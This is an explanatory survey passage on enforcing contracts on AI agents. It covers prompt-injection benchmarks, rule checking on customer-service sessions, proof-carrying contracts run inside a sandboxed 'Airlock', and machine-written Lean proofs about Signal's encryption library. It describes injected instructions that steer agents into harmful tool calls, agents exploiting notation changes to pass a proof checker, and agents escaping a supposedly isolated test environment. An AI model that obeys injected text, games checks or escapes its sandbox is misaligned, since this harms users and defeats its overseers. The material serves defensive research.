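SOPBench is a favourable test for contracts because its procedures are already explicit and structured. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded sessions in which various models had broken the rules, the contracts detected only about 75 percent of them. They attribute nearly all the misses to gaps in the contracts' coverage. The 98 percent from the live test is therefore not an estimate of how many violations the contracts would catch elsewhere. False alarms were rare, at under 1 percent of safe sessions for 19 of the 23 models.

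### Hidden instructions in recorded sessions

AgentDojo is a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a search result. For this test, Xiao and colleagues replayed recordings of 22 language models instead of running any agents, and checked each tool call up to the first one that a contract blocked.

The contracts blocked a call with side effects if its target came from a tool's output, the user had not mentioned it, and it was not among the task's legitimate targets. This rule is a safety property that approximates an information-flow requirement. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, and the false-positive rate on legitimate work was 0.8 percent.

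Xiao and colleagues wrote these contracts without knowing the attacks, but they took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A company would have to supply its own list of legitimate targets. Without one, an agent could not pay a bill using the account number printed on it, because that number also comes from a tool's output.

Replay also leaves out what the agent would have done after a block. It counts a blocked attack as stopped, although a live agent might have tried another harmful call. It counts a wrongly blocked task as failed, although a live agent might have found another way to finish it.

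A second set of contracts reduced successful attacks to 1.7 percent. Xiao and colleagues derived these contracts from the same attacks they used to score them, and they describe the result as an in-sample diagnostic. It does not show how well the contracts would handle new attacks.

For GPT-4o, the contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. A defence in AgentDojo's published results, which uses a language model to restrict the available tools, reduced it to 6.8 percent and completed the same share of attack-free tasks. ContrAgent was faster, adding about 0.16 milliseconds per call, compared with about half a second for the other defence.

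Of the attacks that got past the contracts, 82 percent involved no malicious tool call. Some made the agent abandon its task, and others put the attacker's message into the agent's reply. ContrAgent can search replies for fixed patterns, but it cannot check their meaning. The other 18 percent used tool calls whose arguments were all legitimate values. For example, an email might contain an instruction to send a confidential file to a colleague in the user's address book. Nothing in the call itself would distinguish it from an ordinary request.

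### One rule behind a striking result

The contracts can also check sessions that another test counted as successful. τ²-bench scores customer-service agents by whether the company's database ends up in the right state, regardless of how the agent got there. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 rules from the benchmark's policy documents and applied them to 4,464 recorded sessions with four models. They counted a task as reliably completed only if the agent reached the right state and broke no rule in all four attempts.

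By that measure, Claude 3.7 did not reliably complete any task, although it reached the right state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the area. One rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn, accounts for nearly all of this gap in retail and about three-quarters of it in airline and telecoms. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 percent of the sessions with a correct outcome.

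| Area | Right outcome in all four attempts | Also no rule broken | Same, without the rule about turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 60% | 0% | 59% |
| Airline | 36% | 0% | 26% |
| Telecoms | 25% | 0% | 19% |

The rule is part of the policy, so the violations are real, but the zeros alone could make a formatting habit look like a more serious problem. Other violations were more substantial. In telecoms, o4-mini acted before looking up the customer's data usage in 46 percent of its successful sessions. An automaton gives every violation the same weight, so someone has to decide which rules are important enough that breaking them should count as a failure even when the outcome is correct.

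### Simpler rules and probabilistic contracts

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) had already proposed a simpler language for rules on agents. Each rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check and a response. One rule, triggered before a money transfer, asks the user to confirm if the recipient is not a family member. Other responses stop the agent, run a different action or have a language model review the plan.

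In tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and every violation in the driving scenarios. Its rules are easier to read than temporal formulas, but they have no operators for "until" or "eventually". A programmer who wants approval to come before a refund has to write the code for a condition that checks whether it did. With ContrAgent, the programmer writes the order in the contract itself, where a program can check it for some kinds of conflict.

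*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) takes account of the fact that a language model may behave differently each time it runs. Its contracts divide rules into hard ones, which the agent must never break, and soft ones, which it may break if it recovers in time. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, give the full definition. If the preconditions hold at the start, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract when

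P(no hard rule is broken during the session) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft rules satisfied drops below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps) ≥ p.

With five soft rules, p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent may break one soft rule indefinitely, but if it breaks two at once, it has three steps to repair at least one. It must meet this condition in at least 95 percent of sessions and, separately, avoid all hard violations in at least 95 percent. Both requirements concern rates across many sessions, so one bad session cannot show that the agent fails them, whereas ContrAgent's verdict applies to a single session.

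When several agents work together, the first paper's method multiplies their reliabilities, which assumes that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this assumption in 18,000 runs of a task in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90 percent of the runs in which at least one failed.

Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail in 10 percent of runs. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1 percent of runs. With the measured overlap, both fail in about 9.5 percent, so the reviewer catches very few of the writer's failures. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly, but choosing one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

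Reliability guarantees can become very weak if they don't assume that agents fail independently. Four agents that each succeed in 75 percent of runs could each fail in a different quarter of them, so that no run succeeds from start to finish. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents succeeded and failed together, and calculated the lowest reliability consistent with those measurements. For one four-stage system, they could guarantee a reliability of only about 41 percent.

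## Contracts that require a proof before each action

ContrAgent itself decides whether to allow a tool call, so it can enforce only rules that it can evaluate when the call is made. Another option is to require the agent to prove that the call is acceptable and have the gatekeeper check the proof. Finding a proof may take a long search, but checking one only requires confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it.

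This division of work comes from proof-carrying code, a method for running programs from untrusted sources. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) applied it to the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a faulty program can damage everything else on the machine. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and anyone who supplies a program attaches a formal proof that the program obeys it. The kernel runs the program only if the proof is valid. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* pointed out that the host can check the proof without cryptography or an outside authority. The supplier's honesty doesn't matter either, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on who supplied it.

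The host must trust the logic in which suppliers write their proofs. Earlier versions of the method included the type rules of a programming language in that logic, so a mistake in those rules could have led the host to accept an unsafe program. Appel and Felty (1999) instead had the supplier prove the type rules as lemmas in a general-purpose logic, which reduced what the host had to trust.

A proof of this kind covers everything a program can do when it runs. Nobody can supply one for an agent built on a large language model, so *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a separate proof for each tool call. This proof covers what the call may do, regardless of why the agent makes it.

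### A family hires a travel agent

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agency runs the agent for its own business, and the family cannot inspect it. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant:

- The agent commits at most €2,000, including fees.
- The family's passport goes only to the consulate.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

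The agency earns €300, separate from the travel budget, once bookings for all three nights are confirmed and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

The agent runs inside the Airlock, a sandbox that holds the passport and the €300. The contract's tools are the agent's only way to affect anything outside. Anyone may host an Airlock, because both parties can confirm which software it runs through remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware certifies the software it has loaded. The agent reasons and calls tools as it normally would, but it attaches to each call a proof written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. If the checker rejects the proof, the call doesn't run, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

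Each tool has two parts, a routine that carries out the action and a model that describes what may happen. The model refers to the system's state, which consists of the facts the contract needs, such as the money committed, the bookings, the ratings and the time. For a tool T with input i, the relation

D_T(i, s, s′)

holds if a call that starts in state s may pass through or end in state s′. The model has to allow for errors, timeouts and outside events such as the arrival of an email. It may include states that never actually occur, but it must not leave out any that can.

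The agent sees only part of the state, written View(s). In the travel contract, it sees the task records and the messages it has retrieved, but not the contents of the passport.

### What the agent has to prove

Write C(s) if state s satisfies all the clauses. When the agent has the view v and proposes to call T with input i, it has to prove

∀s [ View(s) = v ∧ C(s) ⇒ ∃s′ D_T(i, s, s′) ∧ ∀s′ (D_T(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)) ],

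where s ranges over the states in which the contract is active. In words, take every state that satisfies the clauses and that the agent cannot rule out from what it sees. From each of these states, the tool's model must admit at least one outcome, and every outcome it admits must satisfy the clauses. Ciliberto and his co-authors call this statement the obligation.

The Airlock writes the obligation itself, from the contract and the agent's view, so the agent cannot substitute an easier statement. If an agent could redefine the obligation to mean "true", a trivial proof would pass the checker. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case in which agents exploited changes of notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs.

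Suppose nothing is committed yet and the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora, which has a recorded rating of 8, for the first night at up to €900. The model allows states where the booking has not gone through and the total is still €0, and states where it has and the total is €900. Both totals are within the budget, the rating is high enough, and nobody receives the passport. Lean's automation can turn this argument into a proof in one line.

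With €900 committed, the agent might consider several calls:

| Proposed call | What the model admits | Can the agent prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a hotel rated 8 for up to €500 | total of €900 or €1,400 | yes |
| Book a hotel rated 8 for up to €1,200 | total of €900 or €2,100 | no, because €2,100 exceeds the budget |
| Book an unrated hotel for up to €500 | a booking without a rating of at least 7 | no |
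| Send the passport to an address from an email | disclosure to someone other than the consulate | no |

The obligation in the second row is false and has no valid proof, because the agent cannot rule out that the booking succeeds. This holds even though the hotel may be full, in which case the call would do no harm. The email in the last row could be a prompt injection, and the Airlock blocks the call without needing to detect the attack.

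The agent can base its proof only on information it can see. If the contract did not give the agent access to the running total, the agent would have to allow for the total already being €2,000, so it could not justify booking any room that costs money.

A fixed rule, such as a cap of €600 per night, could also protect the budget, but it would reject a first night at €900 even if the other two cost €500 each, for a total of €1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that any safe rule based on the same view and models permits only calls whose obligations are true. This result resembles the theorem that a shield interferes as little as possible.

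But the obligation doesn't make the agent plan well. An agent that spends €1,900 on the first night satisfies every clause, even though it has only €100 left for the other two. The agency probably won't earn its €300, but the family may still have to pay for an expensive room.

### Calls outside the model

The obligation requires the model to admit at least one outcome because the Airlock would otherwise approve calls that the model does not cover. Suppose the booking tool's model describes only payments in euros, and the agent asks to book a room for 3,000 Swiss francs. The model admits no outcome for this call, so every admitted outcome trivially satisfies the clauses, just as every system satisfies a contract whose assumption no run can meet. The agent could prove this in one line, and the routine might still charge the family. The Airlock has to reject the call because nobody has described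 what the call would do.

The same requirement lets contract authors restrict a tool simply by removing from its model every starting state in which the agent should not use it. The tool that pays the agency, for example, has outcomes only in states where the trip is arranged and the visa granted, so the agent has to prove both before it can collect the €300.

### What happens between calls

The world changes while the agent prepares its next request, so the Airlock repeatedly runs a control step that the agent cannot invoke. This step starts the contract only once the starting conditions are met, such as the Airlock holding the €300. After that, it can wait, correct a problem or close the contract. In the travel contract, it waits until the consulate refuses the visa or the deadline approaches, and then refunds the family.

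A contract for cloud computing needs more active control. Suppose a company lets an agent run jobs within a budget B. The bill so far is b, the running jobs cost at most r per minute, and stopping them takes up to h minutes. The contract's budget clause is

b + rh ≤ B,

which always leaves enough money to stop the jobs. The control step may wait for p minutes only if b + r(p + h) ≤ B. With a budget of €1,000, a rate of €10 per minute, two minutes to stop and a waiting period of five minutes, it can wait when the bill is €900, because the bound is €970. At €940 the bound would be €1,010, so it stops the jobs, and the bill reaches at most €960.

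Control steps may also change the state while the agent works on a proof. The agent therefore chooses a number n and proves that its call is acceptable after any sequence of up to n control steps. A larger n allows more time to find and check the proof, but the proof must cover more possible states. If more than n control steps pass before the checker accepts the proof, the request expires.

Ciliberto and his co-authors present their method as an alternative to working out in advance which actions are safe. In their example of a self-driving car, a crash is easy to identify as unsafe, but the situations in which braking or steering leads to a crash are much harder to list. However, the control step must be able to keep the clauses true from every state that satisfies them. A crash can become unavoidable before it happens, so "the car has not crashed" is not enough as a clause on its own.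 The contract's author has to add a condition such as the minimum distance in RSS, or, for the water tank, exclude the states that the shield's algorithm found to be dangerous. The term rh in the cloud contract serves the same purpose.

Deriving that extra condition is a large part of the work in building a shield, and proof-carrying contracts still require it. They save more work when nothing gets worse while the agent waits. No passport details are disclosed while the agent waits, and a spending total that counts commitments in advance does not rise between bookings, so the family can use the clauses it cares about without deriving an extra condition.

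### Why the clauses always hold

The main theorem concerns any sequence of requests and proposed proofs, including those from an agent that is trying to break the contract. It states that C holds at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes. It rests on four assumptions:

- Sound checking: if the proof checker accepts a proof of a statement, the statement is true.
- Coverage: whenever a model admits some outcome for a call, it includes every state that the call can actually reach, even for a moment.
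- Initialization and control: the control step starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and from any active state that satisfies C, its model admits only states that satisfy C.
- Execution integrity: the Airlock runs one operation at a time, each starting in the state where the previous one ended. It runs a call only with the tool and input for which the checker accepted the proof, and only within the n control steps that the proof covers.

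The proof is by induction on the operations:

1. The control step starts the contract in a state that satisfies C.
2. Suppose an operation begins in a state s that satisfies C. If it is a control step, its model admits only states that satisfy C. By coverage, the control step cannot reach any others.
3. If it is a tool call, the checker has accepted a proof of its obligation, so the obligation is true. The state s lies at most n control steps from the state that the agent viewed, so the obligation covers it. Every outcome that the model admits from s therefore satisfies C, and by coverage the call cannot reach any other state.
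4. The next operation begins where this one ended, so the argument repeats.

The argument stops depending on the agent's reasoning at the third step. Once the checker has accepted the proof, the obligation is true regardless of who wrote the proof or why. This holds even if the agent misunderstood the task, is following an attacker's instructions, or got the proof from a different model. The agency can therefore replace its agent without anyone having to prove the theorem again.

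Ciliberto and his co-authors have published a Lean version of the definitions and proofs, so others can check the mathematics by machine. The theorem establishes only a safety property, and it can guarantee progress only through deadlines. For example, if the clauses require the contract to close by day 30, settlement or termination must begin by then, whatever the agent does.

### From the records to the money

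As with the payment component, a proof about the records does not cover a fee that nobody recorded. If the records show commitments of €1,950 and a hotel then charges a €60 resort fee, the family has spent €2,010, but the records still satisfy C.

To connect the records with the world, let w be the state of the world, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the records s correctly describe w. Let Safe(w) mean that the protection the parties want holds in w. Here, that means the family has actually been charged no more than €2,000. Two further conditions are then necessary.

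Fidelity means that the records stay correct. If ρ(w, s) holds when an operation begins, it must hold throughout that operation, including when charges arrive from outside. It must also hold when the contract starts.

Adequacy means that correct records which satisfy the clauses are enough to protect the family:

ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w).

With both conditions, the theorem about records extends to the world, and Safe(w) holds at every instant until the contract closes.

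The resort fee violates either fidelity or adequacy, depending on what the recorded total is meant to cover. If the total is meant to cover everything the family may have to pay, the fee makes the records wrong, so fidelity fails. If it is meant to cover only room prices, the records are correct, but the clause does not protect the family's total spending, so adequacy fails. The parties therefore have to agree on what each record means before anyone can check it.

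Ciliberto and colleagues describe a payment ledger that prevents this failure if the payment provider cooperates. For each payment j, let r_j be the limit in the ledger, u_j the limit on the payment instruction sent to the provider, and a_j the amount actually charged. The records are correct if, for every payment,

a_j ≤ u_j ≤ r_j.

Adding up all the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total in the ledger, which C keeps within €2,000. The payment routine has to write the ledger entry before it contacts the provider, because a merchant could charge the account immediately. If the routine waited for a receipt, the family would temporarily owe money that was not recorded in the ledger.

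The provider also has to reject any charge above the limit, including fees. If it allows charges to exceed the limit by 5 percent, the routine must record €945 for a €900 room. The inequalities are easy to prove from these conditions, but only the provider can supply evidence that it enforces its limits.

A digital signature can show that a hotel confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will keep the room. If the booking is cancelled on Tuesday, a record that means "the service issued this confirmation on Monday" is still true, but one that means "the hotel is holding the room" becomes false. The first meaning is easier to maintain, but it isn't enough for a family that needs a room. Ciliberto and his co-authors suggest recording an expiry time and relying on the hotel to hold the room until then.

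### Requirements and the world

The distinction between records and the world comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's work on software requirements. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from their 1997 article, distinguishes the machine that developers build from the environment, the part of the real world relevant to the project. Zave writes that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

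"The family pays no more than €2,000" is a requirement because it concerns the environment. "The ledger total never exceeds €2,000" is a specification, which an engineer can build a machine to meet. Domain knowledge, such as the fact that the provider rejects charges above the limit, connects the two. An engineer has to show that the specification and the domain knowledge together imply the requirement. Fidelity and adequacy are parts of this task.

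Part of such a contract has to stay informal. Zave and Jackson use the word "designation" for an informal description of what a formal term refers to in the environment. A proof checker can check proofs that use the term "committed", but it cannot determine whether a resort fee counts as a commitment.

Brian Cantwell Smith had made a more general argument at a 1985 symposium on accidental nuclear war. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that proofs of correctness would not make early-warning systems safe, because a proof relates a program to a model, and nothing in the proof relates the model to the world. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, recounts that an American early-warning system in 1960 mistook the rising moon for a massive missile attack. If the model of the sky had left out the moon, engineers could have proved the system correct and still had the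 false alarm.

Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, wrote in a column quoted by egdaylight that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". If she is right, the weakest point of a contract is usually its requirements rather than the Airlock's enforcement of them.

Proof-carrying contracts do not refute Smith, whom Ciliberto and his co-authors cite in support of their distinction. Adequacy can be proved only after someone has written down ρ, C and Safe, and nobody can prove that Safe expresses what the family wants. Requirements are easy to omit. The travel contract's goal, for example, requires a hotel booking for each night but does not require the hotels to be in the same city, so an agent could book rooms in three different countries and still collect the €300 once the visa arrives.

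The paper gives a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. It accepts that no contract covers everything the parties care about, and suggests using AI systems to draft clauses and to search for useless trips that the clauses would allow.

### Keeping the agent inside the Airlock

The theorem holds however the agent reasons, but it depends on what the agent can access. Suppose the agent finds another way to pay with the family's card and overspends while a control step is running. The guarantee could then fail in several ways. If the records do not change, they no longer describe the world, which violates fidelity. If the records show the overspending but the model of the control step did not include that possibility, coverage fails.

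Enlarging the models to include everything the agent might do would not help. If the agent can overspend during any operation, every model would include an outcome that breaks the contract. The agent could not prove that any call is acceptable, and the control step could not satisfy its own condition.

Ciliberto and colleagues therefore add an assumption of isolation. The agent may act only through calls that the Airlock runs, and nothing else it does may change the world, the records or a routine in progress. Under this assumption, any effect a tool has with the agent present is one it could also have with the agent switched off. Engineers can therefore study the tools once, without any agent, and apply the results to every agent that uses those tools.

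In practice, isolation means running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or passwords. The agent's only network connection, if the contract allows one, is to the company that runs its language model. That company receives everything the agent sends to the model. The passport's contents stay hidden from the agent, but the agent's task records and messages may not stay private. The parties have to accept the company as a recipient or run the model on a machine they trust.

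In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated test environment reached outside systems, so a developer's belief that a sandbox is secure is weak evidence that it is. After such an escape, the theorem would still be correct but would no longer apply to the system. The paper's subtitle, "commitments AI agents cannot break", is true only while the sandbox holds. A more capable agent cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, but it may be better at escaping the sandbox.

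### Ratings that no formula can give

Nobody has a formula for checking some clauses, such as a requirement that a hotel suit a family. For these clauses, the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract. The expert may be a person or a language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. In the travel example, the expert is a model that rates hotels from photos and reviews.

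Suppose Hotel Belvedere pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it. The checker rejects the agent's proof because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent then requests a rating from the expert and receives a 5. A second request returns the same 5, because the Airlock records each verdict and reuses it for the same hotel and evidence. Without this rule, an agent could keep querying an inconsistent model until it returned a 7.

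A hotel could still write its description to get a high rating from the model, in which case the proof shows only that the recorded rating is at least 7. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing a proposed expert on borderline and misleading examples, and specifying in advance what evidence it receives and when new evidence justifies another rating. The hotel clause depends entirely on these tests, because the machine-checked part of the contract gives no protection against a bad expert.

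### Payment on proof of completion

The family could refuse to pay after the agency finishes the work, or the agency could do nothing if the family pays first. To address both risks, the contract has the Airlock hold the €300 and release it when the agent proves that the goal holds.

If the agent claims the money while the visa is still pending, it has nothing valid to submit as a proof. Once all three nights are booked and the records show that the consulate has granted the visa, the proof is simple. The Airlock then starts the payment without asking the family for further approval. Ciliberto and colleagues proved that a contract of this kind ends in at most one way:

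- It never starts, because the starting conditions do not hold.
- It settles, and the goal held when the settlement began.
- It terminates under an agreed condition, such as a deadline.

A second theorem shows that the goal is also met in the world if the records are faithful and the goal is adequate. The family should then actually have rooms and a visa when the payment begins.

None of this guarantees that a bank completes the transfer. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent finds its proof before the deadline, so the agency could arrange the whole trip and still lose its fee. The family also gives up the power to withhold payment when a trip meets the contract's wording but isn't what they wanted.

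### Who answers for each assumption

The family no longer has to trust the agency's agent, but it relies on many other people and companies. Ciliberto and his co-authors propose recording these dependencies in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. They break each assumption into narrower conditions until someone can prove each one, take responsibility for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk.

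For the travel contract, part of the result might look like this:

| Condition | Who could answer for it | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The routine records every payment before issuing it | developer of the payment tool | a proof about the code |
| The agent cannot use the payment credentials | operator of the Airlock | access controls and tests of the sandbox |
| No charge exceeds its limit | payment provider | a binding commitment, with checks of its statements |
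| The hotel keeps the room until the stated expiry | hotel and booking service | a binding commitment |
| The clauses cover what the family cares about | family and agency | review before signing, with the remaining risk accepted |

Developers can reuse much of this work. If a developer packages a payment tool with its model and proofs of coverage and fidelity, other contracts can use the package with different budgets and goals. To combine it with a booking tool, the developer must check that neither tool causes changes that the other's model excludes. If the payment provider changes its rules, the assurance case shows which contracts need another review.

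A provider can accept responsibility for a condition without ensuring that it holds. For example, a provider that promises to compensate the family for excess charges agrees to bear the loss, but the family may still exceed its budget. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that a contract could trigger some remedies automatically, such as a refund from a reserve fund when the provider's statement doesn't match the ledger. The refund tool would need its own model and evidence of fidelity. An automatic remedy can't respond to a failure that doesn't appear in any available record.

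*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes an internet protocol that requires agent contracts to include a liability term that both parties sign, and passes liability down through chains of subcontractors. It is one person's experimental draft, not a standard. It could complement *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, since proofs can prevent some failures and liability terms can allocate the cost of others. But *Proof-Carrying Contracts* covers only one agent under one contract and leaves subcontracts to a planned second paper.

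### People outside the contract

A contract can serve everyone who signs it and still harm other people. Two sellers could use an Airlock to bind their agents to a minimum price, and each would know that the other could not secretly undercut it. Cartels often break down because their members cheat, so reliable enforcement would remove one protection for buyers. Reliable commitments can also make threats more credible.

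Ciliberto and his co-authors acknowledge both dangers. They suggest that hosts could require additional approval or disclosure for certain contracts and restrict the tools those contracts can use. These measures depend on hosts being willing to refuse business, and since anyone may host an Airlock, the parties to a harmful contract could look for a less careful host or run their own. Ciliberto and his co-authors leave the question of which contracts to permit to broader institutions.

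### What remains untested

The paper contains no experiments on how well agents find proofs, what resources the method requires or whether it is useful. The travel example gives only schematic proof scripts, with no success rates or running times. ContrAgent had a live test of how many permitted tasks an agent completes, but this paper has none for an agent that must prove each call acceptable.

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that an evaluation should test whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs before their requests expire, and whether they complete useful work with an acceptable total use of resources, including those needed to write the contract and run the control step. An evaluation should also report completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls, because a system that rejects every call never violates a contract.

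Finding proofs may not be the main difficulty for contracts like the family's, whose obligations require only adding amounts and looking up ratings and recipients. But a conventional program could make the same checks without asking the agent for a proof. Ciliberto and his co-authors concede that a policy engine, which applies fixed permission rules, can enforce the exact obligation when a program can decide whether it holds and someone has worked out the rule. For simple contracts, the Airlock's advantage is therefore mainly that it derives the rule automatically from the clauses and the tool models.

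The advantage should be greater when no program can decide every obligation, or when hidden information and outside events make a general rule too complicated to write. In those cases, an agent is also most likely to fail to find a proof in time. Language models have become much better at writing formal proofs, which makes the approach more plausible than it was when Necula and Lee proposed proof-carrying code. But a good prover cannot make up for a tool model that omits a fee, and the paper does not measure how much work it takes to write accurate models of real payment and booking services.

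## Machine-written proofs about Signal's encryption code

In the Airlock, an agent proves one small statement before each call. AI agents can also prove statements about a large piece of software before anyone relies on it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its agents had proved statements about libsignal, the library that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean, the language Ciliberto and colleagues chose for their contracts.

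The proofs are public, but nobody will read all 6.5 million lines. The agents that wrote them run on Gemini, Google's language model, and nobody understands how its weights produce a proof. As with the Airlock, the guarantee doesn't depend on understanding the proofs or the model, because Lean's proof checker has accepted the proofs. People still have to read the statements that the agents proved, which are also long.

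### What the agents proved

Signal's protocol begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two phones agree on a secret key. One phone can be offline if it has already left the necessary information on a server. A procedure called the Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as the conversation continues. The proofs cover four properties of these two parts:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the secret that the phones agree on.
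- Authentication: each phone is talking to the person it appears to be talking to.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the conversation can become secret again.

A simplified ratchet shows how the last two work. Each phone computes

kₙ₊₁ = H(kₙ),

uses key kₙ for message n, and then deletes it. H is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A thief who copies k₅ can compute k₆ and every later key, but cannot get back to k₄. The earlier messages are safe and the later ones are not. To recover, the phones agree on a fresh secret s and compute k₆ = H(k₅, s), which the thief cannot do without s. If the thief can still read the phone's memory, however, s offers no protection. Signal's documentation makes this distinction too, as Libnanews' *Signal* points out.

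Chaudhuri and his co-authors gave both symbolic and computational proofs. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, and shows that an attacker can never obtain the key by combining intercepted messages. A computational proof lets the attacker be any program with limited computing time, and bounds its probability of success. The bound usually assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

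### From the protocol to the processor

Most verification of cryptographic protocols stops at the design, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. Programmers can still make mistakes when implementing a sound design, and a compiler can introduce more when translating their code into machine instructions. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore verified the compiled library, which consists of instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit processor design found in most phones. They call their proofs the first to connect the security of a widely used protocol to the unmodified code of an implementation.

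Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes the stages of the work. The researchers first set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents. The agents then defined in Lean what AArch64 instructions do, how registers, memory and system calls work, and how Linux runs a program. For example, an instruction that adds one to register x₀ has the definition

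x₀′ = (x₀ + 1) mod 2⁶⁴,

with the processor moving on to the next instruction and everything else staying the same.

Suppose a program uses this instruction to number its messages, and the specification requires the number to increase every time. This fails when the register holds 2⁶⁴ − 1, because the instruction resets it to zero. An agent can prove that the number increases only under the precondition that x₀ is less than 2⁶⁴ − 1, and must then prove that the rest of the program maintains this precondition. The engineers of Ariane 5 needed the same kind of argument for their 16-bit conversion.

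In the next stage, people and agents wrote specifications of libsignal's cryptography. The agents then wrote two large proofs. One, of about 1.2 million lines, covers the reasoning about the protocol. The other, of about 5.3 million lines, connects the machine instructions to the specification. The paper gives the total as 6.5 million lines, which matches the sum of the two parts, but the summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's (2026) announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives it as "over three million".

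Let B be the set of traces that the binary can produce, P the set that the protocol's description allows, and S the set that satisfy a security property. If B ⊆ P and P ⊆ S, then B ⊆ S, so the binary has the property. This argument is enough for a property of single traces, such as "the attacker never obtains the key". A bound on an attacker's probability of success concerns many runs at once, so its proof must also show that the binary uses random values as the description assumes.

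### What people still have to read

The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor definitions. Schneier (2026) welcomed the project in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, a post on his security blog. One reader asked who would read millions of lines of Lean, given that a 350-page paperback has about 10,000 lines. By that measure, the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks, and the trusted part would fill between two and three.

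Experts can get through 900 pages, but this is not light reading. They need to know Lean, cryptography and the processor, and a small mistake can matter a great deal. For the simplified ratchet, forward secrecy might read:

for all i < j, an attacker who copies kⱼ from a phone cannot read message i.

If someone wrote i < j − 1 instead, the statement would no longer cover the message just before the theft. Lean would still accept a proof of this weaker statement.

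DeepMind's experts drafted the specifications with several AI models and reviewed every one. After the proofs were complete, agents audited them and marked about 1 percent of the codebase for human review. One percent of 6.5 million lines would be 65,000, more than the whole trusted part, so the two figures probably don't describe the same lines. Letting agents choose which specifications people see would be risky, since an agent could overlook the one that matters. That risk is much smaller when people read all the specifications anyway and the kernel, Lean's small core proof checker, has checked the rest.

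In the paper, the researchers write that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. They also describe the work as a stress test for the published literature on the protocol. According to Xataka, Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired that he doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be taking an exam it had written itself.

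Mathematicians have an easier time agreeing on what a proof must show. In late November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation behind Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result a day later. That proof is longer than the Signal one, but mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the hypothesis means, while there was no agreed formal statement of what it means for libsignal to be secure.

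### The trusted base

The kernel is far smaller than the network verifiers in the 2026 competition, so there is much less to trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) makes a similar point about solvers, the programs that many software verifiers use to decide logical formulas automatically. Such a verifier's verdict depends on both the solver and the translation of the program into the solver's input. z3, a popular solver, has had dozens of recorded bugs that could make it accept something false.

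Lean has had bugs as well, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a mistake in one is unlikely to occur in another. Anyone who doubts the Signal proofs can therefore check them with a second kernel, which is much easier than reading them.

The guarantee about Signal also depends on several things that no kernel can check:

| Part of the trusted base | How it could fail |
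|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | It accepts an invalid proof. |
| Processor and Linux definitions | A real chip or operating system behaves differently. |
| Security specifications | They omit a property or allow the attacker too little. |
| Low-level cryptographic functions | The mathematics is breakable, or the code is wrong. |
| The installed copy of the library | The phone runs a different build from the one in the proof. |

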